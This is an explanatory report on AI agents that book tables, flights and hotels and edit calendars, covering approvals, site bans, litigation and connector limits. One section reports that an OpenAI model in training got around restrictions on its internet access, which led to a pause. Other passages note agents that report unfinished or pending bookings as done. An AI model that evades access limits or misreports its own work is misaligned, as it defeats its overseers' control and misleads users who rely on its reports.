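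Many users rent a server for the model and connect the desktop program to it. The company that owns the server then handles the screenshots, which removes most of the privacy advantage of running the model locally. A buyer who cares about confidentiality therefore needs to ask where the model runs, even if its weights are open.

Self-hosting also leaves the user without the site permissions, phishing checks and confirmations that OpenAI builds into its products. The user can confine the agent to a virtual machine that contains only a browser and one account, which gives it less reach than any of the commercial products, or let it reach everything on their everyday computer. Self-hosting suits an organisation with technical staff and a rule against sending client records outside. For someone booking a restaurant table, it is far more work than making the booking by hand.

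One practical advantage of a downloaded model is that its maker can't switch it off. OpenAI's customers have had to change products several times in less than two years.

### From Operator to ChatGPT Work

| Launched | Product | Where the agent worked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator | Cloud browser | OpenAI moved its functions into ChatGPT agent and closed the site |
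| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Cloud computer with a browser | No longer available |
| October 2025 | ChatGPT Atlas | Browser on the user's Mac | Shut down on 9 August 2026 |
| July 2026 | ChatGPT Work | Cloud browser, desktop app and Chrome extension | On sale |
| September 2026 | Dots | A cloud computer for each agent | Rolling out to some paying users |

ChatGPT agent could do more than Operator. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) described a system with its own computer that could, for example, look at a user's calendar and brief them on coming meetings. OpenAI limited Plus users to 40 requests a month and Pro users to 400, not counting follow-up answers and login steps.

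Atlas instead brought the agent to the user's machine. OpenAI launched it only for macOS and never released the promised versions for Windows and phones. On 9 July 2026, less than nine months after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the browser and gave users about 30 days to save their data. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI told them to export their bookmarks and treat cookie and session files as sensitive, and warned that open tabs and history might not transfer.

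OpenAI's stated reason was that it was moving Atlas's abilities into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, where it could build a better browser with what it had learned. James Sun of OpenAI made the same point in a post reproduced by Android Authority. According to iClarified (2026), Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, wrote in an internal memo that the company was merging its desktop apps because having so many separate products was slowing development.

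Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, also read the shutdown as consolidation. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI's Browser Isn't Dead, It Just Moved To The ChatGPT App*, saw a change of strategy in a market OpenAI still wanted. Both readings fit the products, because every function that made Atlas an agent has a successor. Low demand may also have contributed, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI's announcement and help page don't give the number of Atlas users.

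The usage figures OpenAI published that day were for Codex. The company reported more than 5 million weekly users, including more than 1 million who used Codex for work other than software development. That work includes documents and spreadsheets, so the figure is of little use for estimating how many people let an agent make bookings.

The replacement at first did less than the product it replaced. OpenAI said the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work handled only public websites at launch. In a thread on the company's forum, *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, one user reported that Work could open LinkedIn but couldn't continue once the site required a login, and asked OpenAI to restore agent mode. OpenAI later added the separate sign-in form, and MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* described its appeal for routine chores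 such as checking whether new sponsors had booked a podcast slot.

In late 2026, every ChatGPT plan, including the free one, comes with the desktop app and its built-in browser. The cloud browser requires a plan above Go, the cheapest paid plan. Users on the free and Go plans can therefore still try an OpenAI agent, but on their own computer, where some of the options give the agent more access to their accounts and files.

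Dots work most independently of the user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe them as agents that stay on between conversations and pursue a goal over time. OpenAI introduced them on 29 September 2026, but Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom couldn't get them at launch. Inc. Russia reported that the user can decide which actions a dot may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take.

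In November, OpenAI began letting dots pay for purchases. ChatGPT Wallet users save a card once, then review the merchant, items and total for each purchase and approve it with a fingerprint or face scan. The dot and the merchant receive a substitute for the card number. *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), a Filipino edition of OpenAI's release notes, lists hotel booking as one use and limits the feature to adult Pro subscribers in the United States with an American card. It also warns that approving a payment doesn't confirm the order.

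### The pause of September 2026

Four days before it introduced dots, OpenAI appeared to have stopped its most capable models from using any tools, after a model in training got around restrictions on its internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) quoted the company as pausing training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for those models. Inference means running a trained model, and operating a browser counts as tool use, so the pause, read literally, could have covered the agents customers were using to book tables.

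The pause seems to have applied only inside OpenAI. When the company lifted it on 1 October, it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI's release notes for late September and October list no suspension of ChatGPT Work or its browsers, though that alone is weak evidence because release notes mostly announce new features. But OpenAI also began offering dots to customers two days before the pause ended, and dots run on GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model.

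Accounts differ on the cause of the incident and on its date, which NDTV gives as 2 September and the Press Trust of India as 20 September. Both reports rely on OpenAI as their source. The company now bars internet access while training its frontier models. Its customers' agents still have internet access because they need it to reach booking pages.

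## Booking a table, room or flight, step by step

To book a restaurant table, a web agent must get the user's constraints, find the right website, search with the right settings and choose an available time. It then fills in the guest's details, reads the deposit and cancellation terms, asks for approval, submits the form and checks that the restaurant has the booking. An early error is hard to notice because every later page repeats the wrong detail.

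### One restaurant booking

Suppose a user wants to book dinner for four on Friday 9 October 2026. They should give the agent the full date, the party size, a range of times, the restaurant or area, and the highest deposit they would accept, and say what it may change if nothing fits. If 7 pm is full, the agent could change the time, the restaurant or the day, and without guidance it may change whichever matters most to the user. The user can see this mistake in the agent's first proposal, which meets most of the request but is unsuitable, such as a table at 9:30 pm for a family with small children.

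Next the agent chooses a site, which may be the restaurant's own or a booking service such as OpenTable. The likely error is choosing the wrong branch or a restaurant with the same name in another town. The name will look right, so the user has to check the address. Engadget's *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026) relays a law firm's example in which an AI concierge booked a non-refundable hotel room in Naples, Florida, for a traveller flying to Naples, Italy. The agent may also land on a malicious page, which is more a security problem than a booking one.

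On the site, the agent sets the date, time and number of guests. Booking forms often start with today's date and a party of two, and some return to those settings when the page reloads. *The Tatkal test for AI agent Instinct* (Kawale, 2026) describes dates reverting while the agent tried to buy Kawale a train ticket. If the date reverts on a restaurant site, the agent gets a list of free tables for the wrong evening. It can detect the error by checking the date and party size at the top of the results page.

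Another diner can take a free time shown in the results while the agent is still filling in the form. The agent can also mistake a seat at the bar, or a place on a waiting list, for a table. ChatGPT can both book tables and join waitlists on the review site Yelp (Komando, 2026, *ChatGPT can book restaurant reservations for you*), so the user needs to know which it has done. The wording on the restaurant's page usually makes this clear.

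At popular restaurants, finding an open table is the hardest step. A reviewer in The Indian Express' *Put your AI agents to work with these 5 killer tasks* spent two weeks in October 2026 with OpenAI's dots and Muse, a personal agent that Meta had launched the month before. The reviewer wanted a table at Sun Moon Studio, a 12-seat restaurant in Oakland, California, where other people had taken every slot the reviewer tried to book. The reviewer allowed both agents to take any table that came free. Both failed repeatedly, until dots reported that it had reached the confirmation screen for a table in late November. The agent could keep checking while the reviewer did other things, which helps when tables open up unpredictably but matters much less at a restaurant with room on most nights.

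The form then asks for a name, phone number and email address. An agent may enter an old email address from the user's account or the browser's saved details, which sends the restaurant's messages to an inbox nobody reads. The first sign of this is that no confirmation arrives. Agents can also skip optional fields. If the user mentioned a nut allergy and the only place to enter it is a "special requests" box, the agent may leave the box empty and the kitchen may never be told. The confirmation screen will still look normal.

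Before submitting, the agent should read the payment and cancellation terms. A restaurant charges a deposit immediately, but with a card guarantee it charges the guest only for cancelling late or not turning up. If the fee is $25 a person for cancelling less than 24 hours ahead, a user who books a table for four at 7:30 pm on Friday will owe $100 for cancelling after 7:30 pm on Thursday. These terms are often behind a link or below the booking button, so an agent can miss them. The user can notice the mistake when the agent asks for approval without mentioning any terms, or later, when a charge appears on the card.

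Once the user approves, the agent submits the form and must check whether the booking went through. It may report success when the page shows an error, or press the button twice and make two bookings. Engadget warns that AI assistants can show a booking as "confirmed" while it is still pending. The best evidence is a message in the user's inbox from the restaurant or booking service, with a reference number. A booking listed in the user's account is nearly as good, and the agent's statement is the weakest evidence. The user should compare the message with their original request, since the agent's summary may contain the same mistake as the booking. The agent can then add the event to the calendar.

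### What an approval can catch

Confirmations are the main protection against these errors, and OpenAI's tests of Operator, described earlier, give the most detailed figures on them. Because the tests found 5 serious errors in a sample of only 100 prompts, the true rate could be between about 2 and 11 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval). The tests still help to estimate how much protection a confirmation gives.

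OpenAI's policy was that Operator should ask the user before finalising any action with an effect outside the conversation, such as completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. On average across 20 categories of risky action, it asked in 92 per cent of the cases where it should have. This measure, called recall, doesn't penalise unnecessary questions, so a model that asked before every click would score 100 per cent.

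The system card gives no method for OpenAI's estimate that its safeguards, mainly confirmations, cut the risk by about 90 per cent, but the figure looks like the result for an attentive user. If the agent asks for confirmation before 92 per cent of mistakes, users would have to stop about 98 per cent of those to reach a 90 per cent reduction. If they stopped half, the reduction would be 46 per cent. This calculation is rough, because other safeguards contributed and the 92 and 90 per cent figures come from different sets of tasks.

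OpenAI's tests measured whether Operator asked for approval, but not whether users read the request before answering. Someone who has approved twenty correct bookings has little reason to study the next one, and an agent that asks too often probably makes users less attentive. Operator had one feature aimed at inattention, a "watch mode" that paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page on sites where mistakes could do more harm, such as email services. It couldn't ensure that users who stayed on the page read it.

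The wording of the question matters too. In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator names the recipient and subject of an email it has drafted before asking whether to send it, so a user could catch a wrong recipient. In another, Operator has selected all the emails under a label and asks whether to delete them without saying how many there are. The user has to look at the screenshot to find out. Two of the five serious errors in the earlier test were bulk changes to email labels.

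OpenAI's Operator refused some tasks instead of asking for the user's approval. It would not trade stocks, and it declined banking transactions and other high-stakes decisions in 94 per cent of test cases.

Before approving a restaurant booking, the user should check:

- the restaurant's street address
- the weekday, full date and time
- the number of guests and the type of seating
- the name, phone number and email address on the booking
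- the amount due now
- the charge for cancelling and the deadline for avoiding it

Checking these six items on the booking page is safer than checking them in the agent's message, because an agent that misread the page will repeat the mistake when it asks for approval. A user who can't see the page can tell the agent at the start to list all six items in its approval question, and treat any missing item as a warning.

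### What a flight or hotel adds

The exact name usually matters more for a flight than for a restaurant table, because the name on an international ticket has to match the passport. An agent that takes names from an email thread or a loyalty account can pick up a nickname ("Liz" for "Elizabeth"), an old surname, or the account holder's name for every traveller. The mistake may go unnoticed until check-in, but the user can catch it earlier by comparing each name on the payment page with the travel document, letter by letter.

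Airport codes leave even less room for error. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, a guide to buying flights in the travel magazine *Afar*, warns that an agent could choose LAN instead of LAX and send a passenger to Lansing, Michigan, instead of Los Angeles. Users can usually catch the mistake by checking the city name beside the code.

Fares may also change while the agent works, so it should compare the checkout total with the price in the search results and ask the user again if they differ. The cheapest fare may exclude a cabin bag, and adding one later can cost more than choosing a different airline. An agent that sorts by the first price shown will tend to pick the wrong ticket for someone with luggage. The user can prevent this by stating the number and size of bags at the start and asking for a total that includes them.

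Hotels often offer the same room on the same night at two rates, and the lower one may be non-refundable. An agent told only to find the cheapest room will choose the lower rate, even if the guest can't get a refund when plans change. The user needs to check the refund terms, the number of nights, whether the total includes local taxes, and the time zone of the cancellation deadline.

Some agents keep watching the price after booking and alert the user if it drops. Afar notes that travellers have used such alerts to cancel and rebook at a lower fare, although Expedia and Kayak already track prices without an agent. Rebooking saves money only if the first ticket can be refunded or exchanged for credit. An agent with permission to rebook should secure the new fare before it cancels the old one, or the traveller may end up with neither.

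How the agent pays matters more with larger sums. Muse completes purchases through the payment company Stripe, which keeps the card number from the AI, according to Afar. Instinct instead sent Kawale a code for UPI, India's instant payment system, and he entered his PIN himself. A payment step outside the agent's control lets the user check the amount even if the agent fails to ask for approval, though it won't reveal a wrong passenger name.

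### Four ways to finish a booking

Products on sale in 2026 finish bookings in four main ways. Some of these don't require the agent to press the last button, or even to open the booking page.

| How the booking is finished | Who submits it | Main weakness | The site's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent operates the page | The agent, after approval | Slow, and open to misreadings and wrong clicks | None required, but the site can block the agent |
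| The agent hands over a link | The user | The user still has to fill in the form | The same as for a visitor from a search engine |
| A structured protocol or direct connection | The agent, or the user at a final checkout page | Works only with sellers that support it | Has to build and maintain the connection |
| The travel site's own assistant | The assistant, in the company's own systems | Offers only what the company and its partners sell | Runs the assistant |

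Afar's writer compared several of these in November 2026 by searching for a nonstop flight from any Washington-area airport to Cancún, with the dates and baggage requirements fixed. Google's Gemini agent, which costs $20 a month, clicked through dozens of Google Flights screens and took 21 minutes to find a JetBlue flight for $767. It then slowly filled in the traveller's details and stopped for approval before buying. Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine, found a flight that cost $138 less in under 10 seconds and linked to the fare. Muse took three minutes to find the same cheaper fare, explained the trade-offs between the options, and offered to book.

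A test of one route by one writer is too small to rank the products, and fares may have changed between searches. But the difference in speed is large, because the Gemini agent had to operate menus made for people while AI Mode could answer from data Google already held. The agent also stopped for personal details and approval, so the writer couldn't leave it running.

In 2025, CNA Luxury's *What Is agentic AI*, a reprint of a New York Times article, described Google rolling out tools that found restaurant reservations and event tickets but gave users a link to make the booking themselves. Google planned to let people finish flight and hotel bookings inside AI Mode but gave no date. In Afar's test a year later, the writer still had to book the flight through the link.

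The design removes the risk that an agent submits the wrong form, and it fits travellers' stated preferences. Afar cites a Skift survey in which 2 per cent of leisure travellers would let an autonomous agent book a ticket for them. In a 2025 Booking.com survey reported by CNA Luxury, 12 per cent were comfortable with AI making independent decisions. Yet more than 90 per cent of travellers in Skift's research highly trusted AI-generated travel information. A user with that much trust may still book the wrong flight by hand if the link leads to the wrong airport.

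In the third approach, the agent and the seller's system exchange data directly. The agent requests a table or a fare, the system returns the options with prices and terms, and the agent sends back a choice and the customer's details. The Universal Commerce Protocol, an open standard backed by Google, gives shops and agents a common format for these exchanges, so a shop doesn't need a separate arrangement with each AI company. As with a calendar connector, the agent can't click the wrong button, but it can still book the wrong date.

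Many sellers require customers to pay on the seller's own website. Southwest Airlines launched a ChatGPT plugin on 6 October 2026 that lets customers search and compare flights but sends them to Southwest's website to complete the payment themselves, according to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*. The plugin gives customers accurate data, and sending them to the website lets Southwest offer better seats and other extras. Airlines fear losing that opportunity to agents, according to Henry Harteveldt, an airline analyst quoted by Afar.

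The fourth approach is the travel company's own assistant. Lola, backed by Booking.com, appeared in September 2026 and can reserve hotels, restaurants and activities. Its partners include OpenTable, Kayak, Priceline and Agoda, so it could handle the dinner request at any restaurant OpenTable covers. These assistants use live availability. An Expedia executive told the New York Times that Expedia's assistant uses the same data as its ordinary booking pages, which should reduce the number of invented hotels and prices. The assistant can still misunderstand the request, for example by confusing which Naples the user means.

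The company's commercial interests are another concern. Lola is free, but Engadget reports that subscriptions at $5 and $25 a month include hotel discounts and priority access to events. A user who wants the lowest price also has to check other sellers, which a web agent that works across many sites can in principle do.

A link or direct connection, where one exists, is usually better for an ordinary booking. An agent that operates the page is most useful for the many small restaurants and guesthouses that offer neither.

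### Whether the site lets the agent in

A website may also block an agent that operates its pages. Many sites use filters to block automated visitors, and these filters can't easily distinguish a customer's agent from a ticket tout's software.

In September 2026, Kawale asked Instinct to buy a Tatkal ticket, a short-notice ticket that Indian Railways puts on sale at 10 am the day before travel. The agent had his login details and started half an hour before sales opened. The railway's booking site, IRCTC, turned it away 30 times across 22 browser sessions, and the page didn't load until 11 minutes after sales opened. Instinct found no seats on the first-choice train and switched within 18 seconds to another that had 12 left. Kawale got his ticket 21 minutes after sales opened.

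Most of the delay came before the agent had logged in. After logging in, it took about four and a half minutes to reach the payment page, compared with Kawale's target of two, and clicked some wrong payment icons. IRCTC blocks about 46 per cent of its incoming traffic as suspected bots, and an agent that opens a fresh browser every 30 seconds looks much like a bot. India's national payments body is developing a Unified Agent Protocol to verify agents, which could help sites recognise legitimate ones. Until sites accept such a protocol, a user with a hard deadline needs another way to book.

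British restaurant operators are having trouble managing automated reservation requests, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026), which linked the problem to Muse's arrival in Britain. A restaurant that doubts a request may want to speak to the guest, so the booking should include a phone number the user answers.

Other companies forbid agents in their terms. United Airlines changed its rules on 11 November 2026 to require its written permission for any agent that searches, books or buys on its website or app. Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* reports that the ban covers browser extensions and agents built into browsers, even if a person supervises every action. Ordinary browsers, search engines and assistive technology are exempt.

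A traveller who books through a web agent could lose the seat despite having a correct booking and a confirmation email. United's contract classes tickets that web agents book or modify as improper, and the airline will cancel them without notice, Travel Noire reports, although it will honour those from before 11 November. The rule also covers bookings that web agents make through travel agencies and comparison sites.

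United gave three reasons: agents may expose customers' login details, may make unintended purchases or spend air miles, and may break federal rules at check-in, where passengers must declare that their bags hold no banned items. The last reason is strong for check-in but has little to do with booking a seat. Scott Kirby, United's chief executive, gave a commercial reason, telling an audience in Chicago that he didn't want "another middleman". In CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, Harteveldt added that each flight search costs an airline money and that agents can make a great many searches.

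Few customers were using agents when these rules appeared. UA.News' *United Airlines to restrict flight bookings via AI agents* cites figures from Uber, which completed 320 million rides and deliveries in Halloween week. Agents placed 500 of the food orders and requested four of the rides, or about one transaction in 635,000. United had also detected relatively few bookings by agents, so neither company's experience is much evidence of how a site would handle millions of them.

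Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse agent on 20 September 2026. Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon's store saw a message that access by an unauthorised AI agent violated the company's Conditions of Use. Amazon objected that Meta hadn't told it Muse would use the store, that the agent doesn't identify itself, and that it appears to store customers' login details (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon compared agents to food delivery apps, which it argued should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

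### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Amazon had been seeking a court order since November 2025 to stop another agent, the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. The case is the main American test so far of whether a site can keep out an agent that a customer has chosen to use.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the federal law, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss in a year. The dispute centred on the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to identify itself to a website. Perplexity chose not to identify its assistant in that string, which made the assistant harder for Amazon to block.

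On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon while the case continued. According to *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, the central question was whether the customer's consent was enough even though Amazon had refused access, and the judge sided with Amazon.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that order on 4 August based on the preliminary question of who accesses Amazon's computers. Judge Smith (2026) explained in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that the Comet browser runs on the customer's own machine and loads Amazon's pages there. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so on these facts the customer accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool.

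Amazon had argued that Perplexity was responsible because of the servers directing the clicks. It cited a 2016 case in which the same court held a company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Smith answered that the court had simply assumed access in that case. He also said Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity, which he doubted Congress had intended. He found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

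Smith wrote that the ruling created no general law for AI agents and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. Smith added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. The decision therefore does not give users a right to use an agent on a site that forbids agents, or prevent a site from blocking them.

The reasoning also depends on where the browser runs. With a cloud browser, the provider's computer contacts the website, so a court could more easily find that the provider had gained access. The Ninth Circuit didn't rule on cloud browsers, but an AI company can probably rely on the ruling less for a cloud browser than for an agent on the customer's machine.

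Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left it in place on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers.

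Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, the court cut part of the lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, though Amazon still has to prove them (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

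## Reading and changing a calendar

Entering a dinner in a calendar takes fewer steps than booking it, but the calendar may already hold months of other appointments, some shared with other people. An agent with access can look up free times, create an event only the user sees, invite guests, and move or delete existing events. The user can fix most mistakes in private entries, but an invitation or a change to a shared meeting usually reaches other people immediately.

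### What the user can undo

| Task | Likely mistake | Who hears of it at once | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading free times | Missing an event or a whole calendar | Nobody | There is no change to undo, but the user may act on the wrong answer |
| Creating a private event | Wrong date, time or calendar | Nobody, unless others can see the calendar | Yes, by deleting it |
| Inviting other people | Wrong person or wrong time | Every guest, usually by email | The user can cancel the event but can't recall the email |
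| Moving or deleting an event | Wrong event, or a whole series instead of one date | Any guests the event has | Usually, if the event is private; guests may already have acted on the change |

Reading a calendar doesn't change it, but a wrong answer can still do harm. If the agent overlooks an all-day event, it reports Friday evening as free, and the user books a dinner that clashes with a school play. The agent also reads whatever other people have put in the calendar, which may include a malicious invitation.

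A private event is the safest thing to let an agent create, provided the user notices mistakes in time. In OpenAI's tests, Operator created a medication reminder with the wrong date. A user could correct that error in seconds, but could miss a dose if they didn't notice it.

Google's Gemini assistant shows an Undo button after it changes a calendar, but the button can't reverse everything. Google's *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps* gives the example of an email to guests about a modified event. The user can put the meeting back, but guests then receive a second email, and some may already have rearranged their day.

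Some tools send the invitation without a final check by the user. With Gmail's "Help me schedule", Gemini suggests meeting times in the user's reply to an email. Once the recipient picks one, everyone automatically gets an invitation, according to Google's *Gemini can now help you schedule time with others in Gmail*. The user has to check the suggested times before sending the reply.

Moving an event can be harder to reverse than deleting it. Google Calendar keeps deleted events in a bin for about 30 days, but after a move it shows only the new time. If an agent moves the wrong dental appointment from Tuesday to Thursday, the user may have to search their email for the original time. A user can avoid this by telling the agent to include both the old and new times when it asks for confirmation, so that the chat contains a record.

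### Why calendar pages are hard to operate

When OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025, it said the agent had trouble with complex interfaces, such as those for managing calendars and creating slideshows. OpenAI didn't explain why, but the layout of a calendar page suggests several reasons.

In a week view, an event's position on the grid determines its day and time. If each hour is 48 pixels high and events snap to the nearest quarter hour (12 pixels), a click 12 pixels too low makes the event start 15 minutes late, though the same error would still hit most buttons. The agent also has to read the times of existing events by comparing their edges with hour labels at the far side of the screen. When two events overlap, the page makes both narrower and may cut off their titles.

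Dragging requires the agent to get two positions right. To move a dinner from 7 pm to 8 pm, it has to press on the middle of the event, drag down by one hour and release. If it presses on the bottom edge, it lengthens the event instead of moving it. *DragOn* (2026), a benchmark for this skill, points out that dragging comes up repeatedly in tests of whole tasks, while earlier tests of grounding covered almost only clicks. A high score on those earlier tests is therefore weak evidence that a model can drag an event to a new time.

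Pop-ups add steps that the agent can't see in advance. Clicking an empty slot typically opens a small box with a title field and a "Save" button. If the event has guests, another box may appear with options to email them or not. If the event repeats, the agent has to choose whether to change one date or the whole series. An agent that plans several clicks from a single screenshot can easily press the wrong button when one of these boxes appears.

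*Tactile* (2026), a paper on computer-use agents, explains that screenshots usually don't show whether a control is enabled, selected, expanded or focused. Focus determines where typed letters go. If an agent types "dinner" when the title field isn't focused and Google Calendar's keyboard shortcuts are on, the "d" switches to the day view and each "n" moves the calendar forward a day.

*ClawBench* (2026), a test of everyday online tasks, includes an example from Doodle, a site for finding a meeting time. One agent completed the task by choosing each date from 7 to 10 April and typing a time for it, then creating an account and submitting the result. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got stuck on Doodle's weekly grid, whose cells had no stable controls for it to select. It tried about a dozen scripts without entering a single time, then stopped after 47 turns and offered to use another scheduling site.

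GPT-5.4 still failed here when it wrote code, although that approach helps with many web pages. The successful agent used the date and time fields, which most calendar sites also offer in their full event form. A user can prompt an agent to do the same, for example by telling it to open the form and type the start and end times.

An agent may also fill in a form correctly but never save it. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), which tests agents on a range of web applications, an agent running the model Kimi 3.1 Pro prepared a sales order but reached its limit of 50 steps before saving it. The final screenshot showed the order marked "Not Saved". An agent can fail to save a calendar event in the same way, so a completed form is weaker evidence of success than seeing the event in the calendar after the form has closed.

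### The sunrise demonstration

Anthropic's launch video from October 2024 shows both the appeal of a calendar agent and a subtle mistake. An Anthropic researcher who wanted to watch the next day's sunrise with a friend at the Golden Gate Bridge asked Claude to find a viewing spot, check the sunrise time and the drive time from Pacific Heights in San Francisco, and create a calendar event that left enough time to get there.

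Skift listed what Claude did:

1. It searched Google for viewing spots, read a blog post and chose Battery Spencer.
2. It opened Apple Maps and found a driving time of 21 minutes.
3. It searched for the sunrise time, which was 7:22 am.
4. It opened Apple Calendar and created a one-hour event starting at 7:22.
5. It added a note to the event telling the pair to leave by 6:45 and bring warm clothes.

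The plan works if they read the note. Leaving at 6:45 would get them there at 7:06, with 16 minutes to park and walk to the viewpoint. But the event starts at sunrise, so a reminder set for 30 minutes beforehand would go off at 6:52, seven minutes after they should have left. An event starting at 6:45 would have fitted the request better.

Skift's list also has no step where Claude checked whether the researcher was free that morning. Claude didn't invite anyone, so the researcher could have corrected the entry without bothering the friend.

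### What connectors changed

An agent with a connector doesn't have to operate the calendar's on-screen grid. Claude's Google Calendar connector has nine tools, including create_event, update_event and suggest_time, according to Anthropic's *Google Calendar*. When Claude uses these tools, it can't drag an event to the wrong hour or lose text because a field wasn't selected.

Google has built the same kind of link into its browser. Gemini in Chrome can create events in Google Calendar once the user connects Google Workspace, the company's email, calendar and document services, according to Google's *Customize your Gemini in Chrome experience*. When Google brought the assistant to Britain in July 2026, Dsilva (2026), a Google product director, wrote in *We're expanding Gemini in Chrome to users in the U.K.* that people could schedule meetings without leaving the page they were on. So someone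 reading a restaurant's confirmation could ask Gemini to add the dinner without opening the calendar.

Chrome's auto browse feature can also handle scheduling by operating websites. Google says the feature is meant to ask for confirmation before scheduling an event, but Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that it may report an unfinished task as done. The connector is the better choice for a simple Google Calendar entry.

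OpenAI's plugin for Google Calendar can check availability and create events, according to OpenAI's *Plugins and skills*. Engadget's *ChatGPT can work with your iCloud Mail and Calendar* (2026) reported that the company announced plugins for Apple's iCloud Mail and iCloud Calendar on 27 October 2026, and that they are available on every ChatGPT plan and work on the web, desktop computers and iOS. Pro subscribers can also let their dots use them.

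To connect iCloud to ChatGPT, the user creates an app-specific password, which Apple issues for a single connection. The user can revoke it without changing their main Apple password. According to Finance.ua's *ChatGPT теперь можно подключить к iCloud Mail и Calendar*, connecting either iCloud Calendar or iCloud Mail doesn't give ChatGPT access to the other.

Claude's connector has the widest range of the three. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* lists creating, changing and deleting events, setting up recurring meetings, managing guest lists and answering invitations. Anthropic also has a setup page that describes the connector as read-only, but that page is probably out of date, because the connector's list of tools includes ones for creating, updating and deleting events. A user can check by asking Claude to create a trial event with no guests.

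| Assistant and calendar | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app with Google Calendar | Find and create events, change their times and names, cancel them | Can't invite people, or change the location or description of an existing event |
| Gemini in Chrome with Google Calendar | Create events and schedule meetings from another page | The user must connect Google Workspace |
| ChatGPT with Google Calendar | Check availability and create events | Covers only the Google accounts the user has added |
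| ChatGPT with iCloud Calendar | View, create and edit events | Covers only calendars held in iCloud |
| Claude with Google Calendar | Create, change and delete events, manage guests, answer invitations | Covers only the connected Google account |

Limiting what an agent can do can protect the user. Because the Gemini app can't invite people, it can't send a new invitation to the wrong person. But it can reschedule a meeting that already has guests, and those guests may get an email about the change.

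Claude can invite people and reschedule meetings, so its approval settings matter more. By default, it asks before each action. In Auto mode, it can act without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. Manual approval is therefore safer for people who let Claude manage shared meetings.

A connector can also show the agent fewer events than the user sees. Apple's Calendar app can show iCloud and Google events side by side, but ChatGPT's iCloud plugin reads only the iCloud ones. If a user keeps family events in iCloud and work events in Google, ChatGPT may report Friday at 6 pm as free when the app shows a work call then. An agent that views the app through screenshots could see both sets of events.

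Connecting every calendar solves this. ChatGPT users can now add more than one Google Calendar account, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT and Codex now support multiple Gmail and Google Calendar accounts*. The user then has to tell the agent which account to use for new events.

A connector is usually safer than the web page for creating and changing events. The page is still useful for functions the connector lacks. For example, the Gemini app's connector can't add a location to an existing event. Typing one address by hand, though, is often quicker than supervising an agent on the page.

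### A call between London and New York

If an agent works out the wrong time, a connector will still transmit it accurately. Suppose a user in London asks an agent to arrange a call with a colleague in New York for 15:00 London time on Wednesday 28 October 2026. New York is usually five hours behind London, so an agent that relies on the usual difference writes 10:00. The correct time is 11:00, because New York is only four hours behind on that date.

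British clocks go back on 25 October 2026 and American clocks on 1 November. In the week between, the difference is four hours. The table shows the same 15:00 call on three Wednesdays, with UTC, the world's reference time, in the middle.

| Date | London | UTC | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October | 15:00 | 14:00 | 10:00 |
| 28 October | 15:00 | 15:00 | 11:00 |
| 4 November | 15:00 | 15:00 | 10:00 |

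If the Londoner asks for 15:00 and the agent creates the event at 10:00 New York time instead of 11:00, the calendar converts it to 14:00 in London, and both people see the call an hour too early. The Londoner may notice the mistake. If the agent creates the event correctly but writes "10:00 your time" in an email to the New Yorker, the Londoner's calendar looks right and the New Yorker joins an hour early.

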